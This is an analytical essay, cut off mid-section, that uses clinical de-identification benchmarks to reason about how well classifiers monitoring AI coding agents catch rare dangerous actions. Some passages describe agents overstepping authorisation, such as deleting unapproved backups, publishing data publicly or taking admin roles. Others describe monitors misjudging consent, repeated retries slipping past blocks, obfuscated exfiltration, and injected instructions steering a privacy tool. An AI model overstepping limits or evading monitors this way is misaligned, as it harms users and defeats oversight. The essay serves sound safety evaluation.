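# What de-identification benchmarks reveal about the recall of classifiers that monitor AI agents

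## Two detection tasks and how their errors are counted

De-identification means finding the details in a text that could identify a person and removing or replacing them. It is important in medicine because researchers would like to study doctors' and nurses' notes, but US law restricts what a hospital may share while the notes still contain patients' names, addresses and record numbers. De-identification programs have existed since the 1990s. For two decades researchers have scored them against notes that people marked up by hand, so there is a long record of what the programs miss.

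Classifiers that monitor AI agents do a similar job but have a much shorter record. An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer for its user by running commands, editing files and sending data to other services. A monitor is a learned classifier that reads an action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it runs. Monitors are already in everyday use. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made one the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Yet few published tests measure how many dangerous actions such monitors catch, and one of the most informative is based on 52 cases.

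De-identification programs and classifiers that monitor AI agents both search a long stream of mostly harmless items for a few that can cause serious harm if missed. How much we can learn about a poorly measured detection task from a well-measured one depends first on whether a figure such as "95% recall" means the same thing in both, and then on how alike the tasks are.

### A note and a command

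Here is an invented line from a hospital note:

> Ruth Hallam, 93, came in on 14 March from Dunmore with worsening Parkinson's tremor. Daughter Clare can be reached on 555-0142.

A de-identification program should turn it into something like this:

> [NAME], [AGE OVER 89], came in on [DATE] from [TOWN] with worsening Parkinson's tremor. Daughter [NAME] can be reached on [PHONE].

"Parkinson" is also a surname, but here it must not be redacted because it is the diagnosis. A list of surnames cannot distinguish these uses. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Stevens-Johnson syndrome" and "Mr Johnson", which can be told apart only by the surrounding words.

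The usual list of details to remove comes from the Safe Harbor rule, one of two routes to de-identification under the US health privacy law HIPAA. HHS, the US health department, lists 18 categories: names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; social security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; internet protocol addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The rule covers relatives as well as patients, so Clare's name must be removed too. Researchers usually call these details protected health information (PHI).

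Researchers often add to the legal list of identifiers. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) also removed doctors' names and years given without a day or month, which the law lets a hospital keep. About 36% of the identifiers in their labelled notes fell outside the legal definition. Two programs with the same recall may therefore have been measured against different lists. Removing every listed identifier also doesn't make a record anonymous. In *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues (2010) reserve "anonymous" for data that nobody can link back to the patient, and de-identified text often falls well short of that standard.

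Every score in de-identification research measures how well a program's output agrees with human annotations, called reference labels or often the gold standard. Neamatullah and colleagues had three clinicians independently mark up 2,434 nursing notes, ran an early version of their software to find anything they had missed, and asked a fourth clinician to settle the disagreements. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) used two experts and an adjudicator for notes from a French emergency department.

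In the other task, a monitor receives a user's request and the command an agent proposes in response, and must return allow or block. Suppose a user tells an agent that the test server has run out of disk space and asks it to fix the problem. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one called "backups_old", and proposes a command to delete it. The command would be routine if the user had named the folder, but nobody has agreed to lose the backups, and the deletion may be irreversible.

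This is an overeager action, meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal in good faith but exceeds what the user authorised. Real cases are similar. Anthropic describes two that the monitor blocked. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an agent setting up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control.

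### Four counts and the rates they give

Any detector of this kind sorts items into four groups, and all the usual rates are calculated from the number of items in each. Meldau and colleagues provide a clear set of these counts. They trained a model to find people's names in reports of suspected side effects sent to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, then tested it on 5,042 randomly chosen reports. Each item is a token, which is roughly a word.

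| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a name | 155 | 24 | 179 |
| Anything else | 127 | 263,145 | 263,272 |

Recall is the share of the items the system should catch that it does catch, here 155 of 179, or 87%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of those items that it misses, 24 of 179, or 13%. Precision is the share of flagged items that the system was right to flag, 155 of 282, or 55%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags, 127 of 263,272, or about 0.05%. The base rate is the share of all the items the system reads that it should catch, 179 of 263,451, or about 7 in 10,000.

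A false-positive rate of 0.05% and a precision of 55% can look like descriptions of two different programs. The base rate reconciles them:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When names are this scarce, even a tiny error rate on the other quarter of a million words produces nearly as many false flags as true ones. The same model reached a precision of 98.7% on the test portion of the 2014 i2b2 corpus, a collection of 1,304 hospital records that a US research programme released for a de-identification contest. Names make up about 1.4% of the words there. The model also had a lower false-positive rate on that text, but the higher base rate explains most of the difference in precision. With the recall and false-positive rate from the table and a base rate of 1.4%, the formula gives a precision of 96%. With the same recall and false-positive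 rate but only one name in 100,000 words, it gives less than 2%.

The formula for recall does not include the base rate, so recall is the better figure to carry from one setting to another. But recall is harder to measure when the base rate is low. Meldau and colleagues had to annotate 5,042 reports to collect 179 name tokens, because only 71 of the reports contained any.

Many papers combine recall and precision into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Weighting the two equally suits neither task well, because leaking a name usually does more harm than removing a word unnecessarily. A 2012 study of US veterans' records, *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents*, used a variant that gives recall twice the weight of precision.

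### What counts as one catch

Recall also depends on what the scorer counts. The earlier note about Ruth Hallam contains six identifiers made up of eight words. Suppose a program flags "Ruth" but misses "Hallam", flags "Daughter Clare" where the annotator marked only "Clare", and gets everything else right. Its recall on this note could be any of the following.

| Unit and matching rule | Caught | Recall |
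|---|---|---|
| Word | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Identifier, partial match | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Identifier, fully contained | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Identifier, exact match | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Whole note | 0 of 1 | 0% |

*An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* (Heider and Meystre, 2024) applied the three matching rules to six programs. A partial match requires only that the text the program flagged overlap with the text the annotator marked. A fully contained match requires the flagged text to cover the whole identifier, though it may extend past either end. An exact match requires the flagged text to start and end at the same characters as the annotator's marking.

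The fully contained rule makes the most sense for privacy, because it counts a catch only when no part of the identifier is left exposed. Exact matching counts harmless differences as errors, and some contests also require the right category, as the main score on the 2014 corpus does (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*). A program that deletes a patient's name but labels it a doctor's is then marked wrong, although no reader will see the name. Partial matching is too lenient. Heider and Meystre found that "deid", the program Neamatullah and colleagues released, did tolerably on names under partial matching but worst of all under the fully contained rule, because it usually detected a name but removed too little of it.

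Counting by document instead of by identifier can change measured recall just as much. Dorémus and colleagues counted a note as a success only if every identifier in it was removed. Their best model, Mistral 7B, had a recall of 96% by identifier and 93% by note. Llama 2 7B, a model of similar size, had 80% and 69%. The gap grows with the number of identifiers in each note, because missing one makes the whole note a failure.

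None of these counts reflects how serious a miss is. Thirteen of the Yellow Card reports still contained part of a name after processing. A specialist reviewed them and found that one leak would have identified somebody directly and two could have done so in combination with other details. The other ten were things like stray initials.

Counting a monitor's errors requires the same decisions about units, and the choice is less obvious than it is for words on a page. A script that deletes five folders could count as one dangerous action or five. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a convention in which a chain of joined commands is a single action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor has to evaluate what the script does. Scoring by session (one run of an agent, from the user's first request to the end of the work) would be stricter, for the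 same reason that scoring by note is. Monitors can also make partial catches, such as flagging a data transfer and stopping it after half the data has been sent.

### Where the two tasks correspond, and where they may not

| De-identification | Agent monitoring | What the pairing is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Dangerous action | The item to catch; the basis of recall |
| Note | Session | The larger unit that a single miss can spoil |
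| Hospital | Deployment | The setting, with its own vocabulary and habits, where a tested system may do worse |
| Annotator | Incident reviewer | The person whose decisions become the reference labels |

The two tasks correspond least closely in the last row. An annotator reads every word of a note, including the words no program flagged, but Anthropic drew its 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. A dangerous action that nobody noticed never enters the set, so missing it cannot lower the measured recall.

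Beyond that, there are four differences that could break the comparison, and the evidence on each is uneven.

An annotator can usually recognise an identifier from the text. HHS relies on this in its rule for free text, which requires a listed identifier to be removed "if it is recognizable as an identifier". Some cases are borderline. "5/97" may be a date or a ratio, and a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" may stay in the record because nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address or the scene of a car accident. But whether an agent's action counts as dangerous depends on what the user consented to, which the command itself does not show. When Anthropic examined actions its monitor had wrongly allowed, it found that in most of them the monitor had identified the danger correctly but misjudged consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code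 changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. If most misses are like this, lessons from de-identification about unfamiliar names and abbreviations will help only a little.

People who write nursing notes obscure names only by accident. Neamatullah and colleagues mention "Willaim" for William, and patients who go by a nickname. Of the 44 French notes with a missed place name, 15 involved an abbreviation or acronym and two involved a typing error. An overeager agent doesn't hide its actions either, so its odd commands are more like misspellings than disguises. But an agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted in a web page may hide what it does, and many of the 1,000 synthetic data thefts in Anthropic's tests use obfuscation. De-identification scores may therefore be a reasonable guide to how often a monitor misses actions that nobody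 tried to hide, but they probably overstate its recall on deliberate evasion.

A blocked agent can also try again. Claude Code tells the agent why it was refused and instructs it to look for a safer route, and the agent may continue until it has been refused three times in a row or 20 times in the session. Often the next attempt is harmless. But if an agent kept trying for the same dangerous result, and the monitor had an independent 90% chance of blocking each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 27% of the time. Real attempts will not be independent, since an exact repeat should be easy to block again, while a reworded command has to be detected afresh. In medical notes, by contrast, repetition helps the defender, because the program of Neamatullah and colleagues keeps a list of the names it has found for a patient and searches the patient's notes for them again.

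Finally, identifiers are common in most of the text that researchers have used, while dangerous actions are rare. Zhao and colleagues counted 28,867 identifiers in the 2014 corpus, or about 22 per record. Nursing notes had roughly 0.64 each before Neamatullah and colleagues added harder examples. The Yellow Card reports, with names in 71 of 5,042, are probably the nearest medical equivalent to an agent's stream of actions. Anthropic attributes the size of its own test set, 52 actions, to rarity, since the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture and label it. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, published in 2026, had 7,464 names in its evaluation set. One extra miss lowers recall by about a hundredth of a percentage point among those names, but by almost two points among Anthropic's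 52 actions.

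## Benchmark scores: high average recall and missed rare categories

Much of what researchers know about de-identification recall comes from three contests called shared tasks. The organisers mark up hospital records by hand, give some to every team for training, and score each team's program on the rest. The best programs have done very well on average, but dates and names dominate that average, and the same programs often fail on kinds of identifiers that appear only a few times.

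### The shared tasks of 2006, 2014 and 2016

The US research programme i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) ran the first shared task in 2006. Seven teams tested programs on discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits replaced every real identifier with an invented one and made the test deliberately hard, as they describe in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (2007). They created names by shuffling the syllables of real ones, such as "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial Hospital", so most were not in any dictionary. They also named some patients and doctors after diseases, treatments and medical tests. The best programs still had F1 scores above 98%.

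All the programs had the most trouble with places and phone numbers. The training records contained 5,167 dates but only 144 places. Even the program that did best on places completely missed 38 of the 119 in the test records. The test records contained only three ages over 90, too few to tell whether a program can find them.

In 2014 i2b2 and the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston ran a larger task with a longer list of identifiers, including professions, countries and all ages. Its 1,304 records follow 296 patients over time, because details that reveal nothing in one record can identify a patient when combined with details from others. In 2016 a research programme called CEGS N-GRID ran a third task, using 1,000 psychiatric notes. Heider and Meystre report that this corpus is no longer available because of privacy concerns, although the organisers de-identified it before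 release. All three sets of records came from Partners HealthCare.

The 2014 corpus became the standard benchmark. *Automatic detection of protected health information from clinic narratives* (Yang and Garibaldi, 2015) describes the winning program, which had a recall of 90.9% and an F1 score of 93.6%. By 2020, Zhao and colleagues had reached a recall of 95.4% and an F1 score of 96.8%, the best result published up to then, by combining two learned models with rules derived automatically from the training records. Their system missed about 530 identifiers, roughly half of the 1,039 that the winning program missed.

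### Twenty-four identifiers among 11,462

Yang and Garibaldi published their counts for every category in the 2014 test records. They counted an identifier as correct only if it matched exactly and had the right category, as in the contest's main score.

| Category | Training examples | Test identifiers | Correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7,495 | 4,980 | 4,812 | 97% |
| Doctors' names | 2,877 | 1,912 | 1,758 | 92% |
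| Patients' names | 1,315 | 879 | 797 | 91% |
| Hospitals | 1,437 | 875 | 727 | 83% |
| Professions | 234 | 179 | 107 | 60% |
| Streets | 216 | 136 | 132 | 97% |
| Countries | 66 | 117 | 22 | 19% |
| Organisations | 124 | 82 | 25 | 30% |
| Other locations | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Device numbers | 7 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Fax numbers | 8 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Email addresses | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Eight further categories | 3,598 | 2,278 | 2,038 | 89% |
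| All 20 categories | 17,385 | 11,462 | 10,423 | 91% |

Dates make up 43% of the test identifiers, and 72.1% of those in labelled notes from Baylor, in Texas. In the test set, device numbers, fax numbers, email addresses and "other locations" add up to 24 identifiers, or 0.2%. The winning program got five of these 24 right, gave two the wrong category and missed the other 17. Its overall recall was 90.9%. This would have risen to 91.1% if it had got all 24 right, and would still have rounded to 90.9% if it had got none right.

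The usual overall figure is micro-averaged recall, which pools all the identifiers:

micro-averaged recall = identifiers caught in all categories ÷ identifiers in all categories

Macro-averaged recall gives each category the same weight, however few identifiers it contains:

macro-averaged recall = sum of the recalls of the categories ÷ number of categories

A program that found everything in the 2014 test records except those 24 identifiers would have a micro-averaged recall of 11,438 ÷ 11,462, or 99.8%. Its macro-averaged recall would be 80%, because it would have perfect recall in 16 categories and zero in four. By the counts above, the actual winner had a micro-averaged recall of 91% and a macro-averaged recall of 73%.

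Pooled recall can hide a serious failure even in a category that isn't tiny. A program that missed all 879 patient names but found everything else would be useless, yet its micro-averaged recall would be 92.3%, higher than the winner's.

Macro-averaging, though, gives a lot of weight to very little evidence. The one email address in the test records counts for as much as the 4,980 dates. If the winning program had missed that address, its macro-averaged recall would have dropped from 73% to 68%. Recall for a small category is also a rough estimate. Finding three of eight device numbers gives a recall of 38%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

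A macro-averaged recall can also be high when a program misses rare categories, depending on what is averaged. Yang and Garibaldi report a macro-averaged recall of 91.6%, but they averaged over records instead of categories. Most records contain no device number or email address, so a program can fail on these and hardly lower that average.

### The same pattern in other programs and other notes

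Heider and Meystre tested six freely available programs, without retraining them, on the three shared-task corpora and on 728 notes of eight kinds from their own university. Average recall on names ranged from 48.8% for deid to 95.9% for CliniDeID, which Heider and Meystre had described in an earlier paper. No program was best on every corpus and every category.

Some failures occurred because a program wasn't designed to look for a category. NLM Scrubber, from the US National Library of Medicine, found 88.1% of names on average, but it doesn't label phone numbers or other contact details. Three of the six programs don't look for occupations. A hospital that saw only an overall recall figure couldn't tell whether a program was bad at finding some kind of identifier or didn't look for it. Two programs, MIST and NeuroNER, also found doctors' names more reliably than patients' names, although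 patients' names are more revealing. This was partly because they labelled some patients as doctors.

The most recent results come from outside medicine. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes a program that uses text patterns and lists of names to de-identify reports of suspected child abuse in South Australia. In 100 evaluation reports, its recall was between 92% and 100% for names, addresses, phone numbers, dates, times, schools and reference numbers, but 62% for hospitals and 61% for early learning centres. These two categories were rare, with 52 and 17 mentions respectively among about 12,900 identifiers. Recall was about 95% across all identifiers pooled together and 88% when averaged over categories.

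Prisons were on the list of things to remove, but none appeared in the evaluation reports, so the program has no measured recall for them. The figures for the rare categories are also unstable. The program's recall on hospitals was 0.49 in the 200 reports its developers used to build it and 0.62 in the 100 evaluation reports, while its recall on names was 0.93 and 0.92.

### Uncommon names in a common category

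Names are a common category, but some names are very rare. A program can therefore have high recall on names overall and still often miss the names of certain groups of people.

In *In the Name of Fairness*, Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023) tested nine de-identification programs by putting different names into the same notes. They used US data on each group's typical names to make 16 lists that varied by gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the name was popular. Inserting these names into 100 templates based on real discharge records produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. The programs' overall recall ranged from 63% to 97%.

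Most of the programs found popular names more reliably than unusual ones. Performance generally varied more by race than by gender, and no program did worse on women's names than on men's. On average, the programs were better at finding the rarest names associated with White Americans than moderately common names associated with Asian Americans.

Xiao and colleagues compared the programs by averaging how far each group's recall was from the recall for all groups together. By race, NeuroNER had the largest average distance of the nine programs, at 4.5 percentage points, although its overall recall was 94%. They tested a version of NeuroNER trained on the 2014 corpus. Flair, a general language tool, had the highest overall recall and an average distance of 0.6 points. An average distance understates the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, so some patients face a higher risk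 than the 4.5-point average implies.

Many of the hardest names to detect are also ordinary words or places. "An Dizon" and "An Son" had the lowest recall, and "Cleveland Spikes" had the fifth lowest. This ambiguity makes names harder to find, and some groups may have more names of this sort, but that doesn't fully explain the racial gaps in recall. When Xiao and colleagues ran another test using only first names with a second meaning, such as Faith, Prince and Young, the gaps largely remained.

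Better training data reduced the problem. When Xiao and colleagues retrained NeuroNER on clinical notes filled with names from all 16 lists, its recall rose from 95.3% to 97.8% and its average distance by race fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. Retraining on the same notes filled only with popular names lowered its recall to 86.5%. The test names did not appear in training, but they came from the same lists, so the improvement may be smaller for kinds of names that the lists left out.

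Large language models recognise far more names than these older programs, but they still do worse on unusual ones. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) used over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as the surname "Adomite", which resembles the mineral "adamite". The researchers put the names into short passages, including one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and asked 12 models to pick out the personal information. Recall was 20–40% lower than on popular American first names. Newer models generally did better, but even the strongest missed up to 20% on average.

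Pham and colleagues chose names that look like something else and wrote passages that would make sense about either a person or a thing, so their result doesn't mean that a language model would miss a fifth of the names in an ordinary hospital note. A human reader might also hesitate over some of these names, but a cautious program would flag them anyway.

In a related experiment, Pham and colleagues added harmless instructions to some passages, such as a request to keep a term intact while rephrasing the text. The user means this for the chatbot, but a privacy tool that reads the conversation later may follow it too. The researchers tested Clio, which Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models without revealing who took part. When a passage contained both an ambiguous name and such an instruction, the name could become four times as likely to leak into the summary.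 This experiment is closer to a monitor's task, because a monitor also reads text full of instructions addressed to another model.

### Why programs miss rare identifiers

Learned programs need training examples, and rare categories provide few or none. The 2014 training records contained four "other" locations, and most of the 13 in the test records were new to the winning program. The University of Florida notes in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* had no web identifiers in the training set but four in the test set.

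But the number of examples explains only part of the difference. The winning program had 234 training examples of professions and 216 of streets, yet its recall was 60% on professions and 97% on streets. A street usually comes with a word like "Road" or "Street", while a profession can be almost anything. The program missed "veteran" and "cashier" because they weren't on its list of 187 profession words. Terms such as "banking" and "intern" are ambiguous, so they remained hard even after its developers extended the list.

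Programs can miss irregular forms even in categories that mostly follow a pattern. In the 2006 task, the program that did best on phone numbers missed "(692) 673 3025", apparently because of the spacing, and dropped the extension from "678-233-5033, x549". In the child protection reports, staff wrote the equivalent of "EGH" for "Example General Hospital", or "Example High" for "Example High School". Local readers would easily recognize these forms, but they weren't in the official lists that the program used.

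Context can make up for an unfamiliar word. In the 2006 corpus, 91% of hospital names contained a word that was in no dictionary, yet programs found hospitals about as well as identifiers overall. Phrases like "admitted to" and "Medical Center" helped programs recognize them. Place names have fewer such clues, which is one reason Uzuner and colleagues give for the poor results on places. Yang and Garibaldi found that a surname alone, such as "ray", was much harder to detect than a full name. Two of the hardest templates in the study by Xiao and colleagues contained long medication histories, in which names appeared with almost no sentence context.

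These problems tend to occur together. A kind of identifier that few people write down is less likely to have a settled format or to appear in the lists programmers compile. A program then has to depend on context, and it has had few examples from which to learn which context matters.

### Where hand-written rules do better

Without any training examples, a hand-written rule can recognise an identifier that has a fixed form. An email address contains an @ sign, and most phone numbers are groups of digits of known lengths. In the child protection study, text patterns found 99% of addresses and, after rounding, 100% of phone numbers and dates.

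Rules also work well when the possible answers can be listed almost completely. The 2014 winner found only 22 of 117 countries, largely because its list of countries was too short. After the contest, Yang and Garibaldi compiled a list of 1,252 countries, nationalities and languages, and the program found 72 more, raising recall from 19% to 80% without any new training examples. They had already seen what the program missed, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. The remaining misses included misspellings such as "Ghanna". Extending the list of professions to the same length found only 23 more of 179, because professions are much harder to list.

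Rules can also treat people more evenly. Philter, the rule-based program in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, had no measurable gap by race or gender. However, this evenness is of limited use because Philter found only 79% of names, and more than three-quarters of what it flagged as names were something else.

Rules perform poorly on their own. The only purely rule-based program in the 2006 task came last. One team in 2014 wrote a pattern for each of a few standard categories, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Zhao and colleagues report that these patterns had a precision of 98% but found only 1.6% of all identifiers. Most programs have therefore combined rules with learning. In 2006 the best results came from learned models that could use the output of text patterns as one input among many. When Zhao and colleagues removed the rules from their combined program, its F1 score fell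 only from 96.8% to 96.4%. But this average score is a poor measure of the rules' value, because their main use may be in rare categories.

### Do common categories carry most of the risk?

A sensible objection to worrying about 24 identifiers out of 11,462 is that missing 3% of a very common kind of identifier may leak far more than missing every example of a rare kind. On this view, developers with limited time should work on the common kinds and optimise micro-averaged recall.

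The counts support this, at least for the number of errors. The 2014 winner made 19 errors in the four rarest categories, compared with 168 on dates, 154 on doctors' names and 148 on hospitals. In the child protection reports, a recall of 0.92 on 7,464 names means roughly 600 missed mentions, while hospitals and early learning centres together account for about 27. Raising recall on names by one percentage point would remove about 75 misses, nearly three times as many as perfect recall on hospitals and early learning centres would. The study also ranks names as more likely to identify someone than hospitals or schools. The objection is therefore right for these reports, because the most common kind of identifier is also among the most dangerous.

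The argument is less convincing for the 2014 records, where the most common kind of identifier is a date. A single date rarely identifies anyone, while an email address often does. Some of the misses may also matter less than their number suggests. According to the child protection study, a nickname such as "Johnny" left in the text often reveals little.

The winner made 19 errors in the four rarest categories and 1,020 in the others. The 19 would do more harm in total only if they were, on average, more than about 54 times as harmful as the other errors. That seems unlikely for medical notes, where many of the rare items are vague locations.

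For AI agents, a factor of 54 is easy to imagine. Overwriting a file that the user can easily restore is a nuisance, but deleting a company's only copy of its customer database could put it out of business. If the worst actions are also the rarest, they can account for most of the expected harm while barely affecting measured recall. The objection therefore depends on how harm is distributed across agents' actions, which a de-identification benchmark can't measure.

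How the harm is spread across patients also matters, not just the total. A program that often misses the name "An" will probably miss it in note after note about the same patient, leaving that patient exposed even though the average patient is well protected.

### The prediction for monitors

If monitors fail the way de-identification programs do, their overall recall will be weak evidence of how well they catch the rarest kinds of harm. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 1,000 dangerous actions, of which 990 are everyday mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder and ten are attempts to turn off security logging. A monitor that catches every everyday mistake but misses all ten attempts has a recall of 99%. A smaller test set would contain too few rare cases to reveal the problem. For example, a kind of harm that makes up 2% of Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions would appear only once.

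The results above also suggest that monitors should have the highest recall on dangerous commands with a recognisable form, such as a command that wipes a disk. Hand-written rules could cover many of these. Recall should be lower when a harmless-looking command is dangerous only because of something the user said earlier. It may be lowest on kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the monitors' instructions or training, much as NLM Scrubber cannot label phone numbers.

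The analogy could overstate the problem. The programs of 2014 had to learn each category from labelled examples, while a monitor built on a large language model has already learned a lot about databases and passwords, so it may recognise a kind of harm without labelled examples of it. But the models Pham and colleagues tested had also learned about a broad range of subjects, and their recall still fell sharply on unusual names. A monitor will probably do better on rare harms than the 2014 winner did on "other" locations, where it found none of 13. To find out how much better, a developer would have to collect enough examples of each rare harm and report recall on each separately.

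## Transfer tests: recall at a new hospital or on new kinds of text

The organisers of all three shared tasks took their training and test records from one hospital group, so a program could benefit from earlier exposure to that group's doctors, abbreviations and letter layouts. Another hospital may not get the same recall, because its notes differ from the ones the developers used. Researchers call this difference domain shift and run transfer tests to measure how much it lowers recall.

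In a transfer test, researchers build a program with labelled notes from one source and measure its recall on other notes from that source. They then run the unchanged program on labelled notes from a different source and measure how much recall drops. Often they then adapt the program, usually by training it further on some of the new notes, and test it again on the rest to see how much of the lost recall it regains.

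### From Boston to Florida

*A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, published in 2019, follows all of these steps. The researchers trained a neural network on the 2014 corpus and then tested it at the University of Florida's health system. Three people labelled a sample of 500 Florida notes of many types, from progress notes to radiology reports. The 200 notes set aside for testing contained 3,200 identifiers.

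They also made the two sets of labels agree before comparing scores. For example, they dropped weekdays, holidays, states and countries from both, because US law doesn't require hospitals to remove them. Most of the change in recall should therefore come from differences in the notes, not in what counts as an identifier.

Under a relaxed rule that doesn't require exact boundaries, the network's recall was 95.0% on held-out notes from the 2014 corpus and 86.5% on the Florida notes. The miss rate rose from 5.0% to 13.5%, so a Florida patient's details were almost three times as likely to stay in the text.

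| Version of the network | Recall in Florida | Missed, of 3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 2014 corpus | 86.5% | 432 |
| With grammar and word-shape features added | 90.4% | 307 |
| With lists of names, cities and postcodes as well | 91.7% | 267 |
| All features, trained only on Florida notes | 92.8% | 231 |
| All features, trained on the 2014 corpus, then on Florida notes | 94.0% | 192 |
| All features, trained on both sets together | 94.8% | 165 |

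The added features and lists recovered about 60% of the lost recall before the network had trained on any labelled Florida notes. The lists included the names of people and health providers at the Florida hospitals, which many hospitals could supply from their own records. Adding 233 labelled Florida notes brought recall almost back to its original level. The researchers preferred fine-tuning, which meant training on the 2014 corpus first and then on the Florida notes, because it took less time and had a slightly higher F1 score. But training on both sets together left 27 fewer identifiers in the text, so a hospital that cares most about privacy might prefer that method.

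The recovery was uneven across types of identifier. After fine-tuning, the network found 98% of dates and 95% of names, but only 63% of institutions and 47% of cities. Institutions and cities made up 5% of the test identifiers but 35% of those the network still missed. It also still missed all four web identifiers.

### The 2016 "sight unseen" track

The third shared task included a transfer test for many programs at once. In the "sight unseen" track, teams had to run their existing programs on psychiatric notes without first training them on those notes. The CEGS N-GRID (2016) timetable gave teams four days, from 6 to 10 June, to return their output. The organisers released the labelled training notes on 11 June, and teams then had two months to prepare for a second test.

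Stubbs, Filannino and Uzuner, who organised the task, reported a best F1 score of 79.9% for the unmodified programs and 91.4% after training. F1 scores don't show how much of the gap was lost recall, and the teams and test notes also differed between the two rounds. Still, a gap of more than 11 points between the best entries is large, and the notes came from the same hospital group as the 2014 corpus, so a program can score much lower when only the kind of note changes.

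### Where a recall of 39% came from

Burkin (2026) cites a more dramatic result in the introduction to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, an evaluation of an open-source toolkit published in November. A model trained on the 2014 corpus found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023) reported these figures in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*. They ran several programs on six collections of notes and scored all of them in the same way. The table shows recall on names for the learned model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, and for deid, one of the dictionary tools.

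| Notes | RoBERTa | deid |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 corpus | 72% (home) | 81% |
| Boston nursing notes | 39% | 97% (home) |
| 2006 corpus | 63% | 39% |
| Australian pathology reports | 82% | 70% |
| Toronto radiology reports | 14% | 50% |
| Hamilton radiology reports | 63% | 68% |

The comparison of 39% with 97% is accurate but unfair to the learned model, because Neamatullah and colleagues developed deid on these same nursing notes. The other dictionary tool that found 97% also came from work on notes at the same hospital. When deid was tested on unfamiliar text, the invented names of the 2006 corpus, its recall was also 39%.

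The learned model found only 72% of names even in its home corpus, so moving to nursing notes lowered its recall by 33 points, not 58. It did better on Australian pathology reports than on its home corpus. Moore and colleagues suggest that layout explains its worst results. In the 2014 corpus, most names are near the top of the record, close to items such as the record number, while in the nursing notes and the Toronto reports they can appear anywhere.

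Another test gave almost the opposite result. Chen, Bokhari and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Generalizability of Pretrained De-identification Transformer Models on Narrative Nursing Notes*, also trained RoBERTa on the 2014 corpus. They tested it on 1,334 nursing notes from a medical centre in the north-eastern United States, where the model found 99.7% of the names of patients and their relatives or carers. It missed 57 of the 3,336 identifiers of all kinds. Thirty-three of those 57 were ages, missed mainly because spaces were absent or the text was split into words incorrectly. Only two of the 33 ages were over 89 and so protected by law.

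Chen and colleagues' reviewers read the notes alongside the model's output. This may have inflated the score, since a reviewer who sees a page of correct flags can easily miss an unflagged name. But it is hard to believe that reviewers overlooked more than half of all names. Burkin ran a public RoBERTa model, built with the same recipe Chen and colleagues followed, on half of the Boston nursing notes that gave the 39%. By itself it found 87% of the identifiers. That figure isn't directly comparable with recall on names, because it covers every kind of identifier and he counted any overlap as a catch. Still, the 39% was probably more a weakness of one model than a typical effect of moving to nursing notes.

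Two models with similar scores on their home benchmark can differ much more on new text. Chen and colleagues trained a second model, ClinicalBERT, on the same corpus as RoBERTa. When the task was only to separate identifiers from other text, the two models' F1 scores differed by 1.5 points on the 2014 test records and by 9.8 points on the nursing notes. ClinicalBERT found only a third of the phone numbers and none of the seven email addresses.

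### Changing the notes or changing the names

A move to a new hospital usually changes both the notes and the identifiers, so it is hard to tell which caused a loss of recall. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) came close to separating them by using the same software to insert invented identifiers into two sets of documents. One set was discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. The other was letters, some handwritten or scanned, in which doctors in Alberta, Canada, referred patients to rheumatologists. Earlier work had already removed the real identifiers from the summaries, and the researchers removed them from the letters.

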